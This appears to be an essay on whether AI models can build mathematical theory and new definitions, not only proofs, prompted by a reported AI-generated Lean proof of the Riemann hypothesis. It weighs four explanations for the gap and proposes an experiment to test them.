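*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, which the security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi published in the same month, divides AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. They give the unit distance conjecture as an example of the second kind, because its solution applied algebraic number theory to a geometry problem. They think an expert in algebraic number theory who looked for a counterexample would probably have found it, but no such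 expert had any reason to look, whereas a language model has been trained on both fields.

Schneier and Rafi had not seen AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework". They didn't blame a shortage of memory, and they write that models have larger working memories than people. If they are right, the usual argument from memory doesn't explain why models are weaker at theory than at proofs. However, a large working memory isn't the same as years of accumulated experience with a subject. Schneier and Rafi expect models to become capable of this kind of creativity eventually, and guess that it will happen "sooner rather than later".

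### What changed in November

Forecasters had to revise their expectations far more than critics of AI theory-building did. Mowshowitz reports that forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, some of them probably stale, still pointed to 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis just before the announcement, and to the 2040s as recently as July. This is a reason to distrust confident estimates of when models will build theories, including those based on what models had failed to do by August.

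Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37". The program AlphaGo played that move against Lee Sedol in 2016. Hardly any human expert would have considered it, but it proved excellent. The comparison fits Claude's proposal about theta lifts quite well. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo didn't have to decide which game was worth playing. Bessis had already objected to comparisons with Go and chess for this reason. He thinks they treat mathematics as a closed system and leave out the work of giving it meaning.

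De Toffoli and Duede are more critical in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it should above all give them insight, so the AI "proofs" don't qualify. But on this definition, the same Lean code could become a proof once someone explained it well, so we can't use the definition to judge what the model was capable of. Their claim that AI proofs have given nobody any insight is also too broad, because experts who worked through the quasi-Riemann proof found connections they hadn't known about.

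They have better support for their claim that the Riemann proof hasn't yet given mathematicians the understanding they wanted. The mathematician Terence Tao argued in a lecture last summer that mathematicians should give more credit for digesting proofs and less for finding them first. McBurnett quotes his view that a theorem eventually needs "its right proof rather than its first proof". Finding the right proof is close to theory-building, since it often means finding the right definitions.

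None of these reactions identifies a new theory in the November proof. They differ mainly over how much that matters.

### Why a definition can be the hard part

Bessis gives an example of what may be missing. He regards a theorem in an unpublished paper as the second best of his career, although it was "shockingly easy to prove". He took about a dozen classical papers in Garside theory and replaced their axioms with slightly more general ones, and most of the old arguments still worked almost unchanged. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state.

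Those definitions turned out to matter more than the theorem. Other mathematicians used them in a 700-page book, and Bessis used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture. He says settling the conjecture made his reputation, but the definitions were the better mathematics.

According to Bessis, mathematicians normally gave credit for theorems and very little for definitions. This worked because solving a famous problem usually required a new concept, so a solved conjecture was good evidence of a conceptual advance. He thinks AI has broken this link, and the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is an example.

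Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, says in a passage quoted by Bessis that he cares most about definitions, but that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. He says one has to find problems on which progress will require a new concept. If he is right, a model that solves hard problems is already doing part of what finding good definitions requires, but nothing may prompt it to go on and formulate them.

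### Four explanations

People who accept that models lag behind in theory-building can explain this in at least four ways, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The architecture prevents it | Models keep failing at theory, even when companies train for it and users ask for it, until the design changes |
| Companies reward proofs that software can check | Models of the same design start to produce useful concepts once training rewards something that concepts help with |
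| Hardly anyone asks for theory | Existing models produce useful concepts when experts ask for them and spend as much computation as they would on a famous problem |
| Concepts take years to judge | Some definitions in the AI-written mathematics of 2026 turn out to be important in the 2030s |

The architectural explanation doesn't fit well with the order in which language models gained their mathematical abilities. They have done best at long arguments with many interlocking parts, where a persistent mental model should be most useful. Their weakness at theory-building can't simply be due to the length of the relevant text. The definition of an ε-uniform pair takes two lines, and the dozen papers that Bessis started from might come to 400,000 tokens, which would fit in a context window of a million.

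A defender could reply that choosing a definition takes a feel for the subject that people develop over years and that a model with frozen weights can't acquire from its context. That is possible, but it is an argument for learning that lasts. We also don't know exactly what architecture Claude has, so its successes don't establish what a plain transformer can do.

The reward explanation fits the general pattern well. *Math after AI* (2026) observes that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that somebody has done something both new and interesting. This makes open problems as attractive to AI companies as they have always been to mathematicians. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Definitions, unlike proofs, can't be tested in this way, so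 his prediction doesn't cover them.

But Bessis's account raises a difficulty for this explanation, because human mathematicians also got most of their credit for theorems, and they built theories anyway. One possible answer is that they had to, because a person can't keep track of a million steps and needs concepts that make an argument short enough to think about. Suppose that a construction takes 100 lines and a proof uses it 1,000 times. Writing it out every time takes 100,000 lines, while defining it once and using its name takes about 1,100. Lean accepts both versions, and a reward based only on correctness is the same for both. A system that can write 17 million lines isn't forced to choose the shorter version, as a person would be.

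If this is right, it reverses the argument from memory. People build theories partly because their memories are poor, as Atiyah's case for theory also suggests, and models may build fewer because they can manage without them. This predicts that a model would introduce more useful definitions if its trainers limited the length of its proofs or rewarded it for making later proofs shorter.

The shortened Riemann proof, which is less than one two-hundredth the length of the original, may provide early evidence. If most of the reduction came from deleting repeated or unnecessary code, we can learn little from it about concepts. If it came from new definitions that replaced many separate arguments, then Claude and the people working with it have already done some theory-building. Brevity isn't a perfect guide, however. Rubinstein reports that another released edition, meant to be readable, has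 about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one.

The third explanation is that few people have asked models to reorganise a subject. Every famous AI result of 2026 answered an existing question, and AI companies prefer problems that everyone has heard of. The zeta run shows how much the request can matter. Claude found nothing in its first session and began the second by explaining why more confidence wouldn't help. It found the result after Sumner insisted on another attempt, and improved it after he asked for a better figure. Nobody has published a comparable effort to get a model to reorganise a subject.

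Bessis's own work suggests an experiment. Researchers could give a model the classical papers on a subject and ask for definitions that would unify them, without telling it what mathematicians did later. Specialists could then compare its suggestions with the definitions that mathematicians eventually adopted, without knowing which were which. The main difficulty is that current models were probably trained on the later papers. The researchers would need a model trained only on older text, or a subject where the new framework was still unpublished.

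The time needed to judge a concept certainly explains part of the gap. New definitions take time to be adopted even when humans write them, and it would be strange if mathematicians had already adopted one from a two-week-old proof that none of them had fully understood. But time doesn't explain what Litt saw in the First Proof solutions. The models' solutions usually introduced no new objects or terminology, which a reader can tell straight away. The experts on the quasi-Riemann proof also didn't need years to conclude that it contained no new concepts.

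The Riemann proof may contain pieces of theory that nobody has recognised yet. The declarations that Rubinstein checked include definitions as well as theorems, and most of the project's code exists only for Lean. Mathematicians now have a strong reason to read the code, because they want to know why the hypothesis is true. If they find that one of its constructions explains the result and start using it elsewhere, they will probably name it and rewrite its definition. It may then be hard to decide whether Claude built that piece of theory or only supplied the material from which someone else built it.
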